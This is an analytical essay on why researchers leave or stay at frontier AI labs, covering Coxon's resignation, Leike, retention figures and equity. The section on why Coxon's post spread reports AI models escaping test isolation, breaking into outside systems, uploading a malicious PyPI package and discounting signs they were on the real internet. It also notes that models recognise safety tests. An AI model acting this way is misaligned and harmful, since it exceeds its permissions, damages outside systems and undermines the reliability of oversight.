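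Carlsmith could fairly object that this calculation leaves out much of his case, because a careful lab may do some good even when a rival leads. If the lab's research and example lower the risk by 1 point in the 70% of cases where it loses, the total benefit rises by 0.7 points to 2.2, and the lab could bring superintelligence forward by almost nine months before it did net harm. But if 2 of the 5 points would have come anyway, from the same researchers working elsewhere, the original benefit falls from 1.5 points to 0.9.

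The sum also holds only if a careful lab stays careful. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to grow: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Anthropic has also removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). A lab may have good reasons to drop such a promise, for instance if it expects its rivals to carry on regardless. But if racing makes the lab less careful, so that it is only 2 points safer than the alternative, the expected benefit of a 30% chance of leading falls to 0.6 points.

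Nobody knows the values of these numbers, and modest changes to them reverse the answer. It is therefore hard to justify being very confident that founding or joining a frontier lab makes the world safer, or that it makes the world more dangerous. Carlsmith says he is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does net good.

### Debt, faith and advertising

Kokotajlo did governance research at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and has talked with people at Anthropic since its early days. He told New York Magazine that he kept hearing the same plan, which was to gain a lot of power, become a player that matters, and then use that power and credibility to do good, for example by promoting sensible regulation. He calls this "moral debt", meaning that the lab does harm now by advancing a technology it admits is dangerous and promises to make up for it later. 不懂经 adds that a lab can put off repaying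 for as long as its competitors keep going.

A lab can deliver some of the benefits it promises along the way. Published alignment research is useful immediately, whatever the company does later. It would be harder for a lab to give up its lead when that became necessary. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was not speaking for it, has said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were ambiguous, he would first ask what stopping could achieve, and whether governments and other companies would take the danger seriously or laugh and carry on.

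That is a sensible question, but it lets a lab delay meeting its commitments because of what others might do, which is roughly Kokotajlo's complaint. The labs' record in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, but OpenAI also began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, according to Nolan.

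In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport disputes premise 1. He was responding to Coxon and to two of Anthropic's current safety researchers, who had publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone. Newport argues that the worry concerns one narrow type of system, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out, running for days with hacking tools, few safety checks and no human supervision. He thinks the companies that choose to build such systems could stop today with almost no effect on their projected revenue. He guesses that they continue because of an ideology of technological salvation, in which a "digital deity" will either heal the world or destroy it.

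He is right that building these systems is a choice, and it is strange for the people building them to say "it's happening anyway." His claim about revenue is much weaker. Customers want agents that can work unsupervised for longer, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as depending on AI that does AI research. If autonomy is worth that much money, commercial pressure may explain the race without any appeal to a deity.

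The religious comparison fits some of what insiders describe. Coxon said that Anthropic staff call themselves "ants" and will readily move to lower-status jobs for the sake of the mission. But people devoted to a cause can also be right about the facts, and the comparison doesn't fit Carlsmith's essay well, because he gives reasons, lists what would make him leave and says he may be making a mistake. The real disagreement is about the technology. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. If he is right, this method won't produce the superintelligence that the labs are racing to build, and the argument for building it first fails. He still expects such agents to do a great deal of harm.

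Another common view is that talk of extinction is marketing, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. A related suspicion is regulatory capture, meaning that established companies frighten governments into passing rules that only they can afford to follow. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, accepts that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of both, but thinks that the warnings deserve to be taken seriously anyway. (His fiancé works at Anthropic, as he discloses.)

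Coxon denied that it was a "marketing stunt". He said many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. He had little to gain from promoting Anthropic, because he left before any of his shares there vested, although he still owns equity in OpenAI. If warnings of extinction sold software, Microsoft and Meta should be issuing them too, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI, and Mark Zuckerberg has consistently dismissed the danger. Wu also remembers OpenAI playing down extreme risks in favour of benefits, as one would expect of a company with something to sell.

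The warnings can be sincere and still help Anthropic's business. A reputation for caution helps the company hire people like Leike and present itself as the "healthy alternative". Evidence that staff mean what they say therefore doesn't rule out that the company is exploiting their fear.

### People with other reasons

Many staff have reasons for their work that have little to do with protecting the world from a worse competitor. Coxon said that when he started, the work felt much like other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI, cared most about jobs. She told New York Magazine that the transition would be hard and painful and that the aim should be to make it gentler on people. She thought people had neglected this subject, which lay between present-day harms such as bias and the distant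 prospect of extinction.

Some people are curious enough about AI to want to see it developed even if it may go badly. Elon Musk has said that AI will most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". A reader who quoted the remark in a comment on Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, had considerable sympathy with it. Carlsmith is more critical of this sort of motive when people use premise 1 to disguise it. His example of a bad justification is that other people will build the technology anyway and "I want to be part of the action".

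For others it is mostly a job. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a start-up she had co-founded, in the summer of 2026, saying the role was harming her health and she wanted a more focused position. Days later, news broke that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). In the weeks before, Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left Google for Anthropic. Meta has also spent heavily to attract leading researchers to its superintelligence group. People who make such moves may believe in each new employer's mission, but an interesting problem, good colleagues and a large offer would explain the moves just as well.

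Money also matters to people who believe in the mission. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he was taking Anthropic equity, which would lose value if he concluded that the company should stop, he agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for security, freedom and perhaps a family. He said of the sum at stake, "I don't turn it down casually." Another Anthropic employee wrote that he couldn't remember ever thinking about his equity when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions.

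## Why do researchers leave?

People can explain the same departure in different ways. Benjamin Mann says that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because safety was not its top priority, while Altman's biographer also found personal quarrels. Daniela Amodei, who led the group with her brother, describes the move more positively. "We were running towards something versus running away from something," she said in a conversation published by Stanford GSB (2026). These accounts may all be true, so a single stated reason for leaving is probably incomplete. Public explanations are also a skewed sample, because someone who leaves for a higher salary has little reason to write about it.

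The eight former employees whom New York Magazine interviewed gave different reasons for leaving. Some feared that people would lose control of AI. Others objected to military work or thought they could study unemployment better outside a company. 不懂经 thinks that these people knew about the dangers all along but lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics, joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. By the time he left, he feared the models Anthropic was about to train, or if not those, the next ones.

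He was mainly afraid that people would stop directing the research. Researchers still had to supply the ideas and spend a lot of effort supervising the models. He thought that later models might have ideas as good as the researchers' own, and that a researcher could then just tell a model to do good research and leave it running. He also told Axios that models noticing when they are being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model can recognise a safety test, the test is a less reliable guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

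Coxon had assumed that by the time superintelligence was close, all of society would be treating AI as a serious problem. Then a conversation with Anthropic's research leadership about the company's plans for the coming year convinced him to leave. In 不懂经's rendering, he did not want to take part and planned to resign and probably tell everyone, but had no idea what would come next.

He announced his resignation on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September. Nolan gives the day as Monday, but Huamani says Tuesday, and the post's timestamp supports her. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post with a time of 12:04 a.m. on 9 September, which is 8:04 p.m. on the 8th in New York if the timestamp is in Universal Time.

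In seven short posts, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He expected superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire power and resources of their own. He called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office messaging program). In the last post, he asked other lab researchers whether they really wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

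The thread sounds harsher than his interviews. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and told CNN that current AI was not yet a threat to civilisation. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. These statements are consistent with the thread if his complaint is about the race itself, because a company could then follow all its safety procedures and still, in his view, act irresponsibly by training the next model. But a reader who saw only "Neither company is acting responsibly" could easily have concluded that he had witnessed negligence.

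Coxon suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could begin by agreeing on restrictions on recursive self-improvement, with wider international agreements to follow. He added in the thread that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Anthropic told WIRED that it had always acknowledged the dangers as well as the benefits, and it has argued for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate. Coxon and his former employer therefore want fairly similar agreements, but they disagree about what a company may do until one exists.

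Coxon also gave up money. He left Anthropic after four months, and he told Axios that its shares start to vest after six. On a four-year schedule, two more months would have earned him an eighth of his grant, or $150,000 if the grant was worth $1.2 million at the original share price. He still has a financial interest in the industry because he keeps his OpenAI equity. But that hardly explains the thread, since he criticised OpenAI more severely than Anthropic and stands to lose money if the public turns against both.

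### Why his post spread

Osterhout's copy of the post, from the following week, shows 169 million views. X counts repeat views by the same person, so Huamani's "more than 100 million people overnight" is probably too high. The post still drew far more views than Jan Leike's resignation post of May 2024, which *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts at 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, reached about a million in two days.

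Politicians also responded quickly. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty.

Coxon attributed the reaction to timing, according to Gizmodo, and pointed to recent cases of models escaping their test environments. In July, OpenAI's models had bypassed the controls isolating them during an internal evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The day after Coxon's post, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Gonzales reports, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.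 Anthropic had first said the models seemed to believe the systems were part of the exercise. It now conceded that this claim was too strong, and found that Claude had discounted signs that it was on the real internet.

Another explanation, from Lichtenberg, is that Americans had turned against data centres between February and September 2026, so a warning about AI reached people who already disliked the industry. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was better informed than Leike, whose post was far more specific about what had gone wrong.

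### Leike and the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. It gave them four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Ten months later both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

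Leike wrote in his resignation thread that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities, and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", meaning that it could not get enough computer time for its experiments. Fortune reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received the share of compute it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

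Almost every research group at a lab wants more computing power, but this frustrated manager's complaint means more than most because OpenAI had chosen the 20% figure itself and announced it publicly. The company could reply that it had promised the 20% over four years and that less than one year had passed. But alignment experiments take time, so a team with a four-year deadline needs a good part of its resources early.

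Sutskever's exit is harder to interpret. In his farewell message, he expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", which doesn't support Leike's complaint. He may have been sincere, polite or bound by an agreement. He had joined other board members in briefly removing Altman in November 2023, and journalists often describe both resignations as protests about safety.

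Other former OpenAI staff describe a slower loss of trust. Daniel Kokotajlo tried to change the company from inside before he left in 2024. He said its leaders were very good at listening seriously to everyone, saying they agreed, and then doing nothing. David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, quit in autumn 2026 and argued that labs should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

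OpenAI has dissolved other teams with similar names. In February 2026 Platformer reported that it had disbanded Mission Alignment, a group of six or seven people who were supposed to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. It made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist" and gave the other members similar work elsewhere in the company. Achiam has since left OpenAI. This was a much smaller change than the end of Superalignment, because Mission Alignment mostly explained the mission and closing it did not stop a programme of technical safety research.

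### Objections to a product or a customer

Researchers who think AI is safe enough to build may still object to what their company sells. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026 when the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She announced her resignation in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

Hitzig's argument was about what people had already confided to ChatGPT, including their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God. She warned that advertising built on this archive could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent" (quoted in Low, 2026). OpenAI had promised not to let advertisements influence ChatGPT's answers or sell users' data to advertisers. Hitzig thought the first advertisements would probably follow those rules, but that the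 company would have a growing financial reason to bend them.

Altman had expressed a similar worry in 2024, when he called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to longform.social. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to the same source. A company losing that much has to find revenue, and advertisements let people who cannot pay keep using the product. Anyone can test Hitzig's case in a few years by checking whether the advertisements have changed the answers, since it doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence.

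In the same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The public evidence doesn't show whether she lost her job over the product, her conduct or a quarrel with her managers.

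The clearest resignation over military work came a month later, in March 2026. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left after the company agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but objected that OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans without court oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation. OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI could be right about the contract's terms, but that would not answer the part of her complaint that was about haste.

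Sharma's departure is often grouped with these, but his reason is much less clear. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and posted a two-page letter on 9 February, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions. That could be a serious criticism of Anthropic or a remark that applies to almost any workplace. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* says he did not specify why he was leaving.

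### Ordinary reasons

Two of xAI's co-founders resigned within 24 hours of each other that same February week, and several news outlets covered them in the same story as Sharma and Hitzig. CNN (2026) reported that "some" of the people leaving had given warnings, but the coverage that Low reposted attributed "many" of the resignations to safety concerns. Both xAI co-founders' farewells were friendly. One of them, Tony Wu, wrote about how much a small team armed with AI could achieve, which sounds more like a plan to start a company than a protest.

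Founding a company is a common reason to leave. David Silver, one of Google DeepMind's earliest employees and a leading expert on reinforcement learning, left to start Ineffable Intelligence. Others went from DeepMind to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported that the lab used to brag that nobody ever left. A founder may own a large part of the new company and choose its research, and a senior post at Google is unlikely to offer either. Founders may also have doubts about their old employer, but they have good reason to keep them quiet because investors and future partners may be listening.

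Some people leave a lab and later return. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines with a group of former colleagues. In January 2026 several key employees, including the co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) treats the episode as part of a cutthroat struggle for talent. Lilian Weng, who had said that the job was harming her health, followed them to OpenAI that summer. Exhaustion is a believable reason for leaving an AI start-up, but her break from the industry was short.

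### Where they went

Researchers' next jobs can help show what they objected to. Leike continued his alignment research at Anthropic, so his objection was to OpenAI rather than to frontier labs in general. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which intends to build only superintelligence, so whatever worries he had did not persuade him that nobody should build it.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also went to Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. He added that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Within a year he had moved to Thinking Machines. Jeff Wu also went from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left Anthropic.

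A smaller group now works on AI from outside the companies. Kokotajlo forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, founded AVERI, which advocates independent audits of the labs' safety measures. He told New York Magazine that companies should not assess their own work. Sharma instead wanted to study poetry and, for a while, to become invisible.

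Coxon seems to have had no job lined up, and he spent his first days out of work giving interviews. That makes his stated motive more credible, because a researcher who calls a company reckless and then joins a competitor has a commercial reason to exaggerate. Leike could be suspected of exaggerating for this reason, but he complained about computing power with reference to a publicly known number, and Fortune's sources supported his complaint.

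### Criticism of public resignations

Public farewells from people leaving AI companies are now common enough that people joke about them. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, posted a parody in which those who leave gaze into the endless night, see shapes in it and go off to study philosophy. Michal Podlewski, quoted in PC Gamer, called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre" and named five people whose letters would fill much of an anthology.

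*Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) lists Coxon and nine other researchers who resigned and now warn about AI. People use this category loosely. The list includes Leike, who accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, but also Sutskever, who praised the company, and Schulman, who denied that he was leaving over its support for alignment. Geoffrey Hinton, who usually appears on such lists, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about AI's dangers, and said that Google had acted very responsibly. Worried researchers don't necessarily accuse their former employers of anything, so the count doesn't show how many of them saw misconduct.

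The most common complaint is vagueness, and in Sharma's case it is fair. Gizmodo noticed that his letter never names the interconnected crises. A footnote explains them as a "poly-crisis" with an underlying "meta-crisis", and cites a book on CosmoErotic Humanism. Nobody at Anthropic could change a policy in response to this, and a regulator would not know what to investigate. Sharma may not have meant the letter for either of them, since it reads more like a personal farewell, although it reached a million people.

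Coxon's critics wanted evidence. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and asked for specific instances of negligence that somebody could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, since he revealed nothing that was not already public. Forlini (2026) reports both comments in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. She shares much of the criticism and wanted emails, screenshots, or the name of a project that someone could shut down.

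Publishing such things would probably break an employee's confidentiality agreement, so their absence from a resignation letter is weak evidence that they don't exist. But Coxon may have had little to publish. He said he had not seen Anthropic cut corners, and acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. Krietzberg's description of him is more accurate than the Axios headline, which called him a whistleblower. Coxon was objecting to a strategy that Anthropic describes in public.

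Coxon's main factual claim was about his colleagues' beliefs, which other people could confirm or deny. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said Coxon was right, and Hubinger's colleague Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate". But Hubinger's estimate doesn't exactly match Coxon's claim. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or about 2030. Hubinger put the chance above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Someone could hold Hubinger's view and still think extinction before 2030 very unlikely.

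Forlini also complained that Coxon gave the public nothing to do. A friend of hers who reports on the arts had asked what to do about the coming apocalypse, and Forlini found no answer in the thread. The thread does propose pacing agreements and perhaps a temporary ban on improving capabilities, and Coxon was more specific with WIRED. But companies and governments would have to arrange these measures, and he didn't say how anyone would enforce them. Forlini still thought the post had some value. Coxon had given up his shares, and by saying so little he may have made it easier for others to speak without proving a case.

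Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, after nearly three years of similar work at OpenAI. The political scientist Ian Bremmer understated this when he expressed surprise that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job", and the headline over Huamani's report overstated it as three years. Four months is a short time in which to judge Anthropic's leaders, so his comparison of the two companies deserves limited weight. His short tenure matters less for his warning about the technology, because, as Lichtenberg points out, more senior people had been giving the same warning since 2023.

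In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball rejects the warning that AI could destroy humanity, whoever gives it, as a story the industry has imposed on everyone else. Coxon learned to think about AI inside that industry, and four months among colleagues who talk about the endgame could make anyone more afraid. Resigning doesn't remove that influence. But Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before any of these companies existed, and he had long believed that general AI was far away. He changed his mind when he saw how well the models worked.

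## How many leave, and what keeps the others?

Newspapers can name about ten researchers who quit a lab and now warn about AI, while Anthropic alone employs about 5,300 people. Outsiders mostly estimate how many people leave for any reason by counting online career profiles. In the best-known count, by a venture-capital firm that tracks hiring, 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta (SignalFire, 2025).

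### What the figures measure

If 10% of a group leave each year, 81% remain after two years (0.9 × 0.9) and 66% after four. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's 80% means it lost about 11% of the group each year, and OpenAI's 67% means it lost about 18%.

Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) described them as employees hired over the last two years, but most people hired in that period wouldn't yet have a two-year record. Anthropic began 2023 with 85 employees and grew to 300 later that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, so the group was probably around a hundred people. At that size, three more departures would have put Anthropic behind DeepMind. Its lead over DeepMind could therefore be due to chance, but its lead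 over OpenAI is much harder to explain that way.

SignalFire took its dates from self-written LinkedIn profiles, and it warns that some are wrong or incomplete. Someone who resigns without a new job may leave the old one on their profile for months, so this method could easily miss people who quit in protest. Profiles also can't show whether an employee resigned or was dismissed. SignalFire left out xAI because the company was too new, and its figure for Meta covers the whole company, not just the AI researchers.

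Growth also makes the figures harder to interpret. Even if nobody had ever left Anthropic, its 300 employees from 2023 would make up less than 6% of its staff in September 2026, so a small share of long-serving staff isn't a sign of unhappiness. Most employees have had little time to leave, so a low yearly attrition rate doesn't show that they are content.

In August 2026, Nolan reported a newer count by Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, and compared how many joined with how many left. The count excluded managers and non-technical staff, and may have missed some researchers.

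| | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied yearly loss | Joiners per leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The number of joiners per leaver depends on hiring as well as retention. If two companies of the same size each lose 100 people a year, but one hires 200 and the other 2,000, their ratios are 2 and 20. Meta came last on two-year retention in May 2025, yet three months later Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that SignalFire's figures made it "Best in Show", because two engineers joined for each one who left. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, and slower hiring may explain some of its fall since then.

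Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. If Anthropic hires 22 people for each one it loses, it gains 21 per departure. A staff of 100 that grows by 152 in a year would therefore lose about seven people. At OpenAI, a staff of 100 would lose about 21. Those losses are roughly 4% of the year's average headcount at Anthropic and 14% at OpenAI. The calculation combines one year's ratio with several years' growth, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but Anthropic seems to keep a larger share of its researchers than OpenAI.

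### Movement between labs

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. It is unclear whether SignalFire adjusted for company size. If it only counted the people who moved, a big company would lose more staff to a small one than it gained, even if everyone were equally willing to move. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, 2.6 times as many as Anthropic, so size would explain only a small part of the eight-to-one ratio. DeepMind had about 2,500, more than eight times as many as Anthropic, which would explain most of the eleven-to-one ratio. Size would explain less as Anthropic grew. SignalFire also expected some imbalance between a fashionable start-up and a large, established team.

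Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three rivals (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). That August, DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up, Discovery Loop.

Some losses sound worse than they are, because the list of famous people who have left a lab will grow over time however well it treats its staff. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, named 29 authors, and 13 have since left. Over five years, that is a loss of about 11% of those remaining each year, close to what SignalFire's figures imply for DeepMind and for Anthropic.

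### The bidding in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally approached researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. The Decoder reported offers of up to $300 million over four years, and OpenAI's head of human resources called Meta's tactics "desperate" and "unethical". Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, turned down the largest reported offer, which could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and exceptional share performance, according to the Wall Street Journal and 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

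Benjamin Mann thought $100 million over four years was cheap for the right person. If a company spends $10 billion a year running its models, an engineer who makes them 1% more efficient saves it $100 million, and Mann spoke of gains of 1% to 5%.

Anthropic did not match the offers. Dario Amodei said that doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, Mann said the company had been "much less affected" than others because staff thought the best they could hope for at Meta was to make money, while "my best-case scenario at Anthropic is we affect the future of humanity". He said he did not blame anyone who accepted, since people's circumstances differ. Mann is a co-founder with an interest in telling this story, and he gave no numbers, but Zeki's ratio of 22 people joining for each one who left fits his claim that few people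 left.

Meta had trouble keeping staff. At least eight employees left its superintelligence group within about two months, Gizmodo reported, citing Business Insider. Some were long-standing Meta staff who went to OpenAI, so not everyone who left was a new recruit who had just accepted Meta's pay offer. Tulloch refused Meta's offer, joined a few months later for undisclosed pay, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving. He had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

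Two other co-founders of Thinking Machines, Luke Metz and Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI but didn't stay long. By August 2026, Metz was at Meta, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026), and Zoph had left for Google.

Meta got some of what it paid for, since it has released competitive models and still attracts a fifth of the people who leave DeepMind. But very large offers may be a poor way to keep people. If $300 million vests evenly over four years, a researcher receives $75 million in the first year. If she leaves then, she gives up $225 million, but she may already have more than she will ever spend.

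### What holds people

For most staff, unvested equity is the most obvious reason to stay, and competition has changed how it vests. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had abolished its vesting cliff for new employees, having cut it from twelve months to six earlier that year. Under a four-year schedule with no cliff, someone who leaves after four months keeps a twelfth of her grant instead of nothing. That makes a job at OpenAI easier to accept and cheaper to leave. Anthropic still had a six-month cliff when Jacob Coxon left, two months before he would have reached it.

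Google and Meta have gone further, offering some researchers large packages they can turn into cash within months, according to Fortune (2026). A younger lab can't easily compete, because its shares may never be worth anything. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Fortune that the departures from that lab "have more to do with money than otherwise".

Retention bonuses work much like vesting, because the company pays them only to people who still work there on a certain date. The incentive to stay is strongest just before that date and nearly disappears just after it.

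Visas can also keep employees from leaving. In the United States, a foreigner on an H-1B visa generally has 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. She can move from OpenAI to Anthropic if her new employer files the paperwork, but it would be much riskier to quit without another job lined up and give press interviews. Visas may therefore do more to prevent public resignations than to prevent moves between labs.

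Top researchers also want computing power and influence over what the company builds, Axios reported in August 2026. A researcher who leaves for a university or a small non-profit usually has much less computing power and loses access to her old employer's unreleased models. A researcher who thinks those models are dangerous may have a stronger reason to stay and study them. Colleagues can also be a reason to stay, but she may follow them if they leave. Two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed John Jumper from DeepMind to Anthropic.

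DeepMind has lost part of what used to attract people. In 2025 it began reviewing papers more strictly before publication and embargoing some for six months, to stop competitors from benefiting. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Current and former staff also mentioned low morale, cash-heavy offers from rivals, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed.

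But few lab employees get calls from Zuckerberg. SignalFire (2026) found that hiring across the technology industry had stalled at 75% of its pre-pandemic level. For someone in sales or product management, a lab job may be the best one available.

### After a listing

Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, a lock-up agreement has let staff sell their shares only in stages. Under the company's prospectus, current and former employees, together with consultants, officers and directors other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offering price. More shares, including investors', become available for sale on 15 December and on three dates in January and early February. A much larger block becomes available after the company's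 annual results, and the rest over the following year.

An employee who resigns during a lock-up keeps her vested shares and can sell them when it ends, so only her unvested shares give her a financial reason to stay. The value of those shares now changes daily. On 20 November, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30, which cut the value of an employee's unvested shares by about a fifth.

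On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* It is too early to answer, but a large exodus seems unlikely in the first few months. Most staff joined within the past two years, so on a four-year schedule they have vested less than half of their first grant. The listing makes leaving easier mainly for the roughly 300 people who were there by 2023. If half of them left, Anthropic would lose less than 3% of its staff and the attrition rate would rise only slightly, but it would lose many of the people who know the company best.

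OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In late October, *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026) reported that people expected the listing in 2027. An approaching listing gives employees a reason to stay and outsiders a reason to join, and both reasons weaken after the listing.

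### Does expecting a last job make people stay?

Mann thinks there is an even chance of superintelligence by about 2028, and he says that he is "not immune to job replacement either". When a new recruit asked why Anthropic had hired people whom AI would soon replace, the recruit was told that the next couple of years are critical to get right. Someone who believes this would lose valuable time by changing jobs, since three months spent settling into a new lab would take up an eighth of those two years.

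Coxon wanted to stop because he thought time was short, but the same belief gives other researchers a reason to accept the best offer they can get now. Axios reported that some expect their expertise to command a premium for only a limited time, because AI may soon do more of the work of building models.

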